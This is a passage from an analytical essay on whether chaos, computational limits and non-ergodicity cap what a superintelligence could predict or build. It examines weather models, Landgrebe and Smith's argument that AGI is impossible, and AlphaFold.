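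It is also unclear whether the adjustments corrected measurement errors or compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu, the error four days ahead fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's network instead, and the forecasts improved about as much. A close fit in hindsight therefore does not show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. In a further test, they kept a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu's forecast, and the gap between the two models' gains narrowed from 64 to 10 percent. The changes that pass this test are more likely to correct real measurement errors.

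Selz and Craig still trust the physics-based models more on this question, and with reason, because GraphCast lacks the process that is supposed to set the limit. But the question is still open. If Vonich and Hakim are right, the limit for forecasting large-scale weather is a month or more instead of two weeks. GraphCast is also chaotic, and its small errors double about once a day, so even their view gives no reason to expect a day-by-day forecast for next year.

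### Does chaos put a cap on intelligence?

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos undermines Laplace's idea that the future is perfectly predictable in principle, even if the world is deterministic. Every instrument has finite precision and every calculation has some numerical error. Better instruments and calculations could reduce these errors, but thermal noise and quantum effects would remain, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out knowing exactly both where a particle is and how fast it is moving. Chaos then amplifies the remaining uncertainty until it affects things people care about, and even unlimited cognitive ability would not recover the lost information.

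This argument is sound for particular events. Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a chaotic system may remain predictable even when the events are not. Nobody can say now whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July 2040, but a climatologist can give a good estimate of how often it rains there in July. Chaos limits prediction more when the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, or when the system can settle into several quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. Even then, some regularities may survive, and Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find ones that people have missed.

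They also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though whether the whole brain does is unsettled. If it does, a superintelligence could not predict exactly how a person would respond, which might make precise, long-term manipulation harder. Two readers of the essay on LessWrong accepted this limit on prediction but denied that power depends on overcoming it. One pointed out that human manipulators already succeed without forecasting anyone's exact thoughts, and the other that a good adviser would propose plans that do not depend on the unpredictable parts.

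Heninger and Johnson had suggested that AGI could be hard to build because, if neurons amplify microscopic noise, engineers who wanted to copy a brain might have to simulate its proteins or even its atoms. Another reply was that brains reliably do improbable things, such as getting people to the moon, while noise has no reliable useful effects, so a random-number generator could contribute whatever noise does to such abilities. This seems right for building a machine that thinks, but not for copying a particular person so exactly that the copy would later make the same choices as the original.

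Chaos also doesn't rule out *understanding* the weather, just as it doesn't rule out understanding earthquakes. Meteorologists can work out how a warmer sea would affect thunderstorms even though they can't predict where a storm will be in three weeks.

### Four results about computation

Laplace's intelligence also needed enough power to analyse its data. Four well-known results concern what calculation can and cannot achieve, even with perfect data.

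In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians call such a problem *undecidable*. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, check whether each is the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one that isn't. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. Computers have checked the even numbers up to four billion billion without finding an exception, but running the program can never show that it will run for ever. A checker that worked for every program would settle this conjecture and many others mechanically. It cannot exist, because a programmer who had one could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

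Kurt Gödel's *incompleteness* theorem of 1931 shows that any consistent list of axioms that a program could write out, and that covers basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. One example is a result about sequences such as the one that starts from 4, written as 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1, or 26. Writing 26 in powers of 3, changing every 3 in those powers to a 4, and subtracting 1 gives 41. The terms keep growing for so many steps that the count has more than a hundred million digits. But Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that this sequence, and every other built the same way, eventually reaches zero. His proof uses infinite numbers, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the usual axioms of arithmetic cannot prove the general result. Mathematicians accept it by relying on stronger axioms, which leave other true statements unprovable.

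*NP-hard* problems have answers that a computer could always find by trying every possibility, but the number of possibilities grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different routes, and twenty allow about 60 million billion. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need two years for twenty cities and about ten million years for twenty-five. Cleverer methods skip most of this work, but most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that no method is fast on every possible map.

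The fourth idea, *computational irreducibility*, comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Under his rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, anyone can work out the colour of any cell at step one million from the binary digits of two numbers, without calculating the rows in between. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated, but nobody knows such a shortcut for it. Wolfram calls a process irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to go through the steps, and he suspects that most complex behaviour is of this kind. This is unproven even for rule 30, and in 2019 he offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether its central column has a shortcut.

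### Worst cases and typical cases

Results on the halting problem and NP-hardness concern methods that must be right every time. In *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that dismissing powerful AI on these grounds relies on several doubtful assumptions at once, including that an AI would need exact answers to the hardest instances and could not find more resources or an easier version of the problem.

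Problems that are intractable or undecidable in general can often be solved in particular cases. In 2006 mathematicians solved a travelling salesman problem by finding the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proving that no shorter one exists, although checking every route would have been infeasible. For a map of 1.9 million towns and settlements across the world, the best known tour is provably within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible one, which is close enough for a delivery firm. Similarly, no general method can determine whether any given program will stop, but programmers often prove that particular programs do. Researchers at Microsoft built a tool that did this automatically for the software that controls printers and other devices.

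Branwen also points out that a small advantage may be worth a great deal in competition. A trader who finds slightly better answers than everyone else can take most of the profit, even if no trader can find the perfect answer.

Typical cases can also be hard, though. Modern encryption depends on problems that seem to be hard on average, such as finding the two prime factors of a six-hundred-digit number. Even a brilliant AGI might be unable to read a well-encrypted message without a new mathematical discovery or a large quantum computer. But people designed encryption to have no usable structure, and since maps, economies and molecules did not come about that way, a worst-case theorem is weak evidence about them.

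### Changing the scale

A process that has no shortcut in full detail may still have one at a larger scale. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this in 2004 for cellular automata of the kind Wolfram studied. One can check a small case by hand. Under rule 146, a cell turns black in only two situations: it and both its neighbours are black, or it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. A random start produces a pattern that looks chaotic. We can divide the row into groups of three cells and call a group full if all three are black.

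Under this rule, three adjacent cells can all be black only if the five cells centred on them were all black one step earlier, and the nine centred on them were all black three steps earlier. So a group of three is full only if it and both neighbouring groups were full three steps before. Anyone can use this to predict, without following the rest of the pattern, that a solid black region 300 groups wide will lose one group at each end every three steps and vanish after 450 steps.

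Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for simplifications like this in all 256 of the simplest automata and found them for 240. They succeeded even with rule 110, which can carry out any computation and so has no general shortcut for predicting its behavior in full detail. Rule 30 was among the 16 for which they found none, though larger groups of cells might still work for it.

The simplified rule ignores groups that are only partly black, which contain nearly all of rule 146's intricate pattern. From a random start, the pattern soon has hardly any fully black groups left, so the prediction is correct but gives almost no information. Coarse-graining helps a forecaster only if it preserves quantities that matter.

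In a gas, the details average out. A litre of air contains about 25 thousand billion billion molecules, and no computer could follow their collisions. Yet if someone halves the volume and keeps the temperature the same, the pressure doubles. Pressure is the average effect of so many impacts that the chaos in each one hardly affects it, and pressure is what an engineer wants to know. The same is true of all the systems Weaver called disorganised, but not of those he called organised. The AI weather models lie somewhere in between. They give up predicting clouds in order to predict large weather systems, and the gain lasts only for days.

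### When the exact answer exists but costs too much

Chemistry falls between a gas and rule 30. Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in molecules since the 1920s, but solving it exactly can take an enormous amount of computation. If a computer describes space with ten points in each direction, one electron needs a thousand numbers. Two electrons need a million, because the computer must store a number for every combination of their positions. The ten electrons of a single water molecule need 10^30 numbers, and the 26 electrons of an iron atom need 10^78, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

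Computational physicists mostly use an approximation called density functional theory, which replaces all those combinations with the average density of electrons at each point in space. Doubling the size of the molecule then multiplies the computing time by roughly eight instead of squaring it. The method is extremely useful, but its errors are hard to foresee. Its standard versions put silicon's band gap, the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current, at about half the measured value. In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), Titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, argues that a superintelligence would face the same steep growth in computing time, so it could not invent a complicated new material or weapon by calculation alone. It would have to run experiments, which take time and which people might notice.

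The argument is strong against the idea that a machine could quickly derive all of chemistry from first principles, but weaker as a claim about how good approximations can become. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the electron density alone determines a molecule's lowest energy, through a formula that nobody has been able to write down. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that computing the exact formula is, in general, too hard even for quantum computers, if the usual conjectures hold. But this is another worst-case result, which need not apply to the real molecules chemists study. In *Accurate and Scalable Exchange-Correlation with Deep Learning* (2025), a team at Microsoft trained a neural network on highly accurate, computationally demanding calculations to approximate the missing part of the formula. Its errors in predicting the energy needed to break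 small molecules into atoms were about as small as those of a good experiment, and it used close to the usual amount of computation. Extending this to large molecules and to materials like silicon is a separate problem, but the network shows that the approximations people had designed by hand could be improved.

### Theorems aimed at AI

Several recent papers apply such theorems to AI. One of the boldest, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, presents a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof has to cover situations and responses with no helpful pattern, but human behaviour has many patterns, and learning systems are built to exploit them. His objection is convincing, and the estimate of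 10^30 years for weather records had a similar weakness.

The amount of computation a language model does for each piece of text it produces depends on the length of the text and the size of the model, but not on the difficulty of the question. *Hallucination Stations* (2025), by Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, argues that if a task takes more steps than this computation allows, the model can neither carry it out correctly nor check someone else's answer to it. This limit applies to a single answer given without any working. People have a similar limit, since they cannot multiply two twenty-digit numbers at a glance but can do it on paper. A model can also take many more steps if it writes out intermediate results or runs a separate program. But if the number of steps grows too fast as the problem gets larger, these aids will not be enough for either people or models.

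Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan claim a real difference between people and machines in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They then prove that no system can be all three. The proof adapts Turing's trick:

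1. A programmer writes a program that asks the AI whether this very program will stop, and then does the opposite of whatever the AI answers.
2. Any answer from the AI would be false, and a safe AI makes no false claims, so it never answers.
3. Without an answer the program waits for ever.
4. A person who trusts the AI can follow these steps and conclude that the program will never stop. The AI cannot say so without making it false.

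The proof works, but it gives people no general advantage. The program contains a copy of one particular AI, and a different AI could answer the question as easily as a person. The same method works on people, as with the question "Will your answer be no?", though a bystander, human or machine, can often say afterwards what the right answer was. The conclusion also depends heavily on the definition of AGI, which excludes a system that fails only on questions about itself. Turing answered a broader version of this argument in 1950 by saying that people had proved limits for machines but merely asserted that the human mind has none.

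### How much room each limit leaves

The limits in this section apply to humans as well as machines, because they follow from how errors grow or how many steps a calculation takes, whether the reasoner is made of neurons or silicon. A human brain is not known to do anything that a computer with enough memory could not imitate. The mathematician Roger Penrose believes that some brain process goes beyond computation. Such a process might let people escape Turing's theorem, but it would not give them more accurate measurements, and there is no good evidence that it exists.

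A superintelligence has fairly little room to improve on current weather forecasts. Forecasts are now useful for about ten days, and a tenfold cut in the initial error would extend that to about fifteen days in the middle latitudes, according to earlier work that Vonich and Hakim cite. A superintelligence might gain those five days, or perhaps another two or three weeks if Vonich and Hakim are right and it found a way to obtain the necessary data. Unaided human forecasters fell far behind long ago, so the comparison here is with people who already use supercomputers and AI.

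As with chaos, large gains in computing power bring only small gains on the hardest NP-hard problems. If each extra city on a route doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more cities. Ordinary route planning leaves an AGI little room for improvement because existing programs are already nearly perfect. Chemistry leaves much more. Solving the exact equation for large molecules will still take too much computation, but current approximations make large errors, and better ones could be extremely valuable. Mathematics leaves the most room in practice. Because of undecidability, no reasoner will ever have a method that settles every mathematical question, but people have settled so few that an AGI could keep proving new theorems indefinitely.

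Meteorologists have measured how quickly an error grows in the atmosphere, but there are no such figures for economies. Economists have searched their data for chaos since the 1980s without agreeing on whether it is there.

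## The claim that complex systems cannot be modelled at all

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think AGI is impossible because nobody can obtain adequate equations for complex systems such as brains and societies. They think this problem is worse than the one in weather forecasting, where meteorologists have good equations for the air and chaos limits only how long forecasts stay useful. They made the case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), kept its core argument in the second edition (2025), and put it in more mathematical terms in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

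### The argument from missing models

Landgrebe and Smith call anything whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, such as a clock, a "logic system". Complex systems are those that people cannot capture this way. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, lists seven features that distinguish them. Their parts come and go, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. An outside source of energy keeps them from settling down. Their behaviour depends on a changing context, and it is both chaotic and "non-ergodic", a term from probability theory that is central to the 2026 paper's argument. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature, including the weather, as complex systems.

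The book's argument runs as follows:

1. An AGI would have to be at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer such a machine is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
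6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Faster computers would not help, because a computer can only run a model that a person or training process has already found. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems are useful for limited purposes. They deny that anyone can build what they call a synoptic and adequate model, meaning one good enough for engineers to reproduce intelligence from it.

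Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, what is physically impossible and what is mathematically impossible, and they place AGI in the last category. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that the book contains no proof that complex systems cannot be modelled, comparable to Turing's proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. It surveys existing modelling methods and finds each inadequate. This supports the claim that nobody *knows* how to model a complex system, which is much weaker than the claim that nobody ever could. For the stronger claim, the book argues that success would take an advance greater than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as good as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport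 replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

Landgrebe and Smith sometimes describe the limit as a human one. In their 2026 paper, they doubt that the human mind can create mathematics that describes a complex system as a whole. Such a limit might prevent people from building an AGI, if building one required that mathematics, but it would not show that economies and brains are impossible for any reasoner to model.

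### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if the average over one very long run equals the average over many separate runs. Someone who rolls one die six million times gets an average close to 3.5, and so do six million people who roll one die each. For a quantity *X* that changes over time, the condition is that

(1/*T*) ∫ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* grows,

where the integral runs from 0 to *T* and E[*X*] is the average over all possible runs. An ergodic system has no separate regions in which a run could get stuck for ever. Otherwise the average over one run would depend on where that run began.

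Landgrebe and Smith's everyday example is a bottle of water at rest. Over a long enough time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle. They say that heating or shaking the bottle makes the motion non-ergodic. (Engineers nevertheless design kettles and boilers that work.)

Their example from economics is a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chance. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 percent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. Over a long run wins and losses come in nearly equal numbers, so one person's wealth shrinks by about 5 percent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

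Suppose everyone starts with £100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, but three of the four results are losses. After a hundred rounds, the average is over £13,000, while the median player has 52 pence. Only about 14 percent of players are ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones hold nearly all the money.

An adviser who looked only at the average would therefore ruin most clients. The gamble is still easy to model because its rule never changes. Someone who watched a single player for a few hundred rounds could work out the rule and calculate every figure above. The player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the factor that multiplies it each round is ergodic, so a forecaster only has to study that factor instead of the wealth.

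Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this response and warn that the example does not generalise, because real complex systems lack its recurring patterns. That may be so, but then the lack of patterns prevents modelling, rather than non-ergodicity, since the gamble is non-ergodic and still easy to model.

### From non-ergodicity to distribution shift

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to AI through the theory of how machines learn from examples. Training adjusts a model *f* until its average error on *n* examples is small:

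training error = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from *y*ᵢ. This average predicts future errors well only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of case is as common in the future as it was in the examples. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. A model trained on photographs of cows in green fields may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

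So far this is standard theory. Landgrebe and Smith then claim that if the process behind the data is non-ergodic, the situations in which a model is used will differ from those in its training data. Human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so in their view this mismatch will always exist and no amount of training data can be adequate.

A non-ergodic process can still be learned from a single run. Suppose one coin lands heads 20 percent of the time and another 80 percent, and someone picks one at random and flips it forever. The average over all possible runs is 50 percent heads, but each run settles at either 20 or 80 percent, so the process is non-ergodic. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80 percent coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After sixteen heads and four tails, those odds are 4¹², or about 17 million to one. The forecaster then knows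 almost certainly which coin was picked, and therefore the chance of heads on every later flip, because the same coin is used throughout.

Mathematicians have proved that, like the coins, any process whose statistics stay the same over time is a mixture of ergodic processes, and that each run follows just one of them. A forecaster may need a very long record to learn which one, but that record comes from the same ergodic process that will produce the rest of the run.

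Ergodicity does not protect a forecaster from distribution shift either. Suppose somebody secretly swaps the two coins about once every million flips. Every run will eventually settle at 50 percent heads, so the process is ergodic. But a forecaster with a record of a thousand flips will probably have seen only one of the coins, and will be badly wrong after the next swap.

The argument holds only if the rules change and the past contains too little information about how they will change. Changing rules alone are not enough, because a learner can often pick up the pattern of the changes. Ice-cream sales, for example, follow different rules in July and January, and shopkeepers learn to plan for both. With ten million flips, the forecaster could learn that the coins get swapped and start giving more weight to recent results.

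The rules of an economy do sometimes change in ways that past data barely cover. When governments closed shops and told people to stay home in the spring of 2020, no forecasting model had learned from anything similar in a modern economy. But many earlier patterns still held. People bought food, and firms without customers ran out of cash.

Landgrebe and Smith's formula leaves out the degree of distribution shift. It states only that some situations met in use were absent from training, which is true of almost every system that works. The AI weather models were trained partly on records from the cooler climate of the 1980s, and they still forecast today's weather well. If 3 percent of the cases a model meets are of an entirely new kind and the rest are distributed as before, its error rate can rise by at most 3 percentage points, however badly it handles the new cases. But this limit counts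 all errors equally, and for a bank the 3 percent might include a financial crisis that bankrupts it.

### Universal approximation and the physics of the brain

The 2026 paper also answers two theoretical arguments for AGI. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. According to the theorem, a neural network with a single layer of artificial neurons between its input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs, if the layer has enough neurons. The argument is that if intelligent behaviour is a function that turns what a person perceives into what the person does, some network can reproduce it.

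Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on a limited amount of data would produce it. They are right, and this is enough to defeat the argument from the theorem. A long enough printed table could also approximate any such function to any chosen accuracy, but that doesn't bring AGI closer.

They add that the theorem covers only fixed functions, whereas in a non-ergodic world there may be no fixed function to imitate. This is less convincing, because a fixed function can produce changing behaviour. The rule "predict heads if most flips so far were heads" never changes, but its predictions adapt to whichever of the two coins is in use. Similarly, the best treatment for a fever changes when a new virus appears, but the rule for choosing a treatment can stay the same if it takes this week's laboratory results as an input. Whether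 training can find rules that adapt well enough is an empirical question that neither the theorem nor non-ergodicity settles.

The other argument comes from physics. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a simple computing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed a stronger version, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. It has to be a quantum computer, because Deutsch showed that an ordinary one cannot meet this standard for quantum systems. The brain is a finite physical system, so by this principle a quantum computer could simulate it, including whatever makes it intelligent.

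Landgrebe and Smith give three replies. First, the principle is an unproven conjecture. Second, simulating a brain would require the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, the equation that governs them, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Third, even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce that brain's history and would not predict the open world around it.

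They claim that nobody will ever be able to supply a model of the brain, though they accept that a computer could simulate the brain if someone did. They are materialists, and they don't claim that the brain breaks the laws of physics or does anything uncomputable. Their claim is very plausible for a simulation that starts from the particles of an actual brain, since no instrument could measure 10²⁶ particles without destroying the brain.

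But an engineer who wants to build an AGI does not need to copy an actual brain. Simon illustrates this with hurricanes. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that produce realistic hurricanes. Likewise, it may be possible to build a generally intelligent system even if it is impossible to copy Barry Smith's brain. The argument is strongest against the hope of living forever as a computer program, because that does require copying a particular brain.

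The reply about the open world fails because it would also rule out general intelligence in people, whose brains don't predict the open world either. A simulated brain would be an AGI if it responded to events as well as the original.

### Do engineers need a full model?

Rapaport's main objection is that AGI does not require perfection. People misunderstand puns, panic in emergencies and crash cars. A self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, and nobody can demand a mathematical proof that it will never have one. Human ability varies widely, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within that range.

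He also thinks good models have to leave things out, as Beck's map of the Underground did. He quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that anyone who tried to take account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

Landgrebe and Smith have also argued that an AGI would need adequate models of the complex systems around it, such as storms and stock markets, because people manage to live among them. Simon objects that people deal with hurricanes largely by using computer models, which are flawed approximations. A machine can cope in the same way, unless living with flawed forecasts doesn't count as coping, in which case people don't cope with hurricanes either.

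Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they never asked for a perfect model. In their view, nobody has a usable model, however rough, of how even a parrot solves a new problem. This answer is fair, because an approximation has to approximate something, and neuroscience has no general theory of problem-solving. But it supports their argument only if engineers must model intelligence before they can build it.

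Engineers have often built things they could not model. Rapaport mentions steam engines, which people built although nobody could calculate the turbulent flow inside them. The Wright brothers couldn't calculate the flow of air over a wing, so they tested about two hundred small wings in a home-made wind tunnel and used the shapes that worked. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the internet, the global economy and large language models. The economy is a doubtful example because nobody designed it, but language models are a better one. Their makers understand the training procedure but cannot say in detail how the finished model arrives at its answers, and they did not need to know this to build it.

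A reader of the post objected that it had missed Landgrebe and Smith's real claim, which is about data. The reader argued that training only works with examples that represent the situations a system will face, and that no data set could represent everything general intelligence has to deal with. This version of the argument is more defensible, but it drops the premise that engineers need a predictive model of the brain, and it depends entirely on the claims about distribution shift.

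In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe language models as partial models of language that produce mostly correct syntax. This seems to understate what the models can do, since Landgrebe and Smith also call them very effective in software engineering when people review their output carefully, and a program with perfect syntax can still do the wrong thing. They also argue at length that faulty tests exaggerate what AI systems can do, though they accept that faulty tests can't prove AGI impossible.

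### What brains are supposed to have

Near the end of the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith concede that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", even though mathematics cannot model them. They call this ability intelligence. Their position therefore differs from the usual argument from human limits, in which people and machines fail for the same reason, because they hold that people succeed where machines fail.

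The concession raises the question of what a brain has that a trained system could not acquire. No learner, human or machine, can use experience to deal with a new situation that has nothing in common with the past, and if there is something in common, a system that learned from the past has something to work with. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need to identify some other difference between brains and machines, and as materialists they cannot say that it lies outside physics.

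It is also doubtful that people do so well without preparation. In 1848 the 105 surviving members of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition left their ships, which had been stuck in the ice for a year and a half, and tried to walk south. They all died in a region where Inuit families had hunted for generations. The sailors had brains as good as the Inuit's, but had not grown up learning to hunt seals through the ice or build snow houses. People do sometimes solve a new problem at the first attempt. In 1970 engineers in Houston worked out how the crew of Apollo 13 could use plastic bags, cardboard and tape to fit square air filters into a system made for round ones, but those engineers had spent years learning about the spacecraft.

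Landgrebe and Smith think machines lack practical intelligence. The 2025 edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* adds a discussion of it, describing it as knowing *how* to do something rather than knowing *that* something is true. Cyclists, for example, know how to stay upright but usually can't state the rule, which is to steer slightly in the direction the bicycle is falling. According to the 2026 paper, practical intelligence works unconsciously, governs most of what people do and supports their conscious thinking, but machines can't have it because nobody could ever make the relevant training data available.

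This point has some merit, because language models learn mainly from text, and people rarely write down what they do without thinking. The 2022 book mentions *One Boy's Day* (1951), in which the psychologist Roger Barker and his colleagues recorded everything that a seven-year-old in a small Kansas town did on 26 April 1949. The record is about 450 pages long. At that rate, an account of the boy's life up to that day would take more than a million pages and still leave out how he kept his balance.

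But data that nobody has written down may still be available. Cameras and motion sensors can record movements that no cyclist could describe, and a robot can learn by practising. In 2023 a racing drone from the University of Zurich beat three human champions on a real course, after its control software learned to fly mostly by trial and error in a simulator. A race course is closed and fairly predictable, so this does not show that a machine could learn to run a primary school classroom, but it does show that a machine can learn a skill without anyone having to put it into words.

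The boy in Kansas learned how to get through a day from seven years of sensory input and whatever structure he had inherited. Instruments can record much of that input, although doing so on a large scale would be expensive and intrusive. His inherited structure is harder to copy, because it came from an extremely long process of selection that no laboratory can repeat, and nobody knows how to read it from his genes. But the human genome contains only about 750 megabytes of information, and evolution shaped it in past environments, so it is also a product of experience and carries no special information about the future. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that engineers will find all this too difficult to reproduce, but they have not identified anything in it that a machine could never acquire.

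## Predicting and steering without a compact theory

A reasoner can sometimes predict or steer a system without a compact theory of it, even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will ever write down adequate equations for a brain or an economy.

Newton's law of gravity is a compact theory that fits on one line and covers both falling apples and the orbits of moons. A counting argument shows that not every system is guaranteed to have such a theory. There are far more long strings of zeros and ones than short ones, so most long strings have no short description, and fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by even ten digits. *Prediction* (2010) applies this result to systems that change over time. A system picked at random from all the mathematically possible ones would almost certainly have no description shorter than its behaviour. Economies and brains were not picked at random, however,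 and coarse-graining, which means describing a system in less detail, can make even some irreducible systems simple.

### What can take a theory's place

A system without a compact theory may have no useful model at all, as with next week's lottery numbers. It may instead have a large learned model, like the AI weather models, which predict well although nobody can state on a page what they have learned. Or it may have a patchwork of local rules that each work over a limited range. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly et al., 2024) gives the example of a mechanical model of the heart, which may describe blood flow well but fail to capture the effects of heart disease because it leaves out changes in gene activity. Using a patchwork also requires knowing where each rule stops working.

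The same system can belong to different categories depending on the question. rfarell (2025) points out in *The Structure of Opacity* that the averages that describe a gas well are useless for predicting which molecule will hit a particular patch of glass at noon.

### Proteins as a test case

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Experiments in the early 1960s showed that many unfolded proteins refold by themselves, so the order of the amino acids must determine the shape. Finding the shape by trying every possibility is infeasible, because even if each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

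AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the final shape without simulating how the chain folds. Its second version, AlphaFold2, works in three steps:

1. It searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences.
2. It looks for positions that change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit, so positions that change together are probably close to each other.
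3. A neural network with about 93 million parameters turns these clues into a position for every atom, with a confidence score for each part of the chain. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had already worked out.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that none of these steps derives the shape from a compact theory of folding, and nobody can fully explain why the network works so well. Lawrence and colleagues infer that folding is to some extent reducible in Wolfram's sense, because AlphaFold predicts the final shape without simulating the folding process. The only known shortcut is the network itself, which has 93 million parameters.

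Researchers measure progress in a contest called CASP, held every two years since 1994, in which entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold2 typically placed the backbone of a protein to within about one ångström, which is less than the width of an atom. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025), it largely solved the problem for single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that entrants in the 2024 contest had not missed the overall fold of any single-protein target. Researchers now also predict the structures of groups of proteins that work together. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes a collaboration that has added almost two million of these predictions to a public database.

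Progress has since slowed. The contest's organisers, CASP (2026), saw signs of a plateau in the 2024 results and devoted the 2026 round to areas where AI still does badly. These include antibodies attached to their targets, RNA molecules without known relatives, and viral proteins with few related sequences. Many of them lack the evolutionary clues that AlphaFold relies on. The 2026 results came out at the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including antibody complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best candidate. A ranking does not measure how accurate the winning structures were, but the method is even further from a compact theory than AlphaFold.

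AlphaFold also leaves problems unsolved. The 2022 paper *AlphaFold2* lists among them the pathway by which a protein folds, the effects of mutations and the influence of the surrounding solution. Many proteins also have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape and work by moving among many shapes. According to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, these regions make up 30 to 40 percent of all human protein, and the newest version sometimes predicts a definite structure for 22 percent of the amino acids in them. Low confidence scores usually warn the user when this happens.

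*The Disordome Paradigm* argues that more data alone would not fix this, because a program that outputs one shape is unsuited to a molecule that has many. The argument is convincing for AlphaFold but not for learned models in general, since a network can output a range of shapes. Some entrants in 2024 produced a range by running AlphaFold2 many times with varied inputs. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* reports that their predictions were still much less accurate than those for proteins with a single shape.

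### Does a good prediction amount to understanding?

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, thinks that prediction and understanding are becoming separate. In his 2020 essay "At the limits of thought", quoted in Mind Matters (2020), he argues that human minds produce theories and explanations, while machines now make extremely good predictions by methods that people cannot follow. Older instruments such as telescopes improved both prediction and understanding. Krakauer thinks scientists now have to ask which kind of knowledge matters more and whether one gets in the way of the other. He still wants them to pursue understanding, and according to the institute's summary of the essay, he expects the most successful future knowledge to combine the two.

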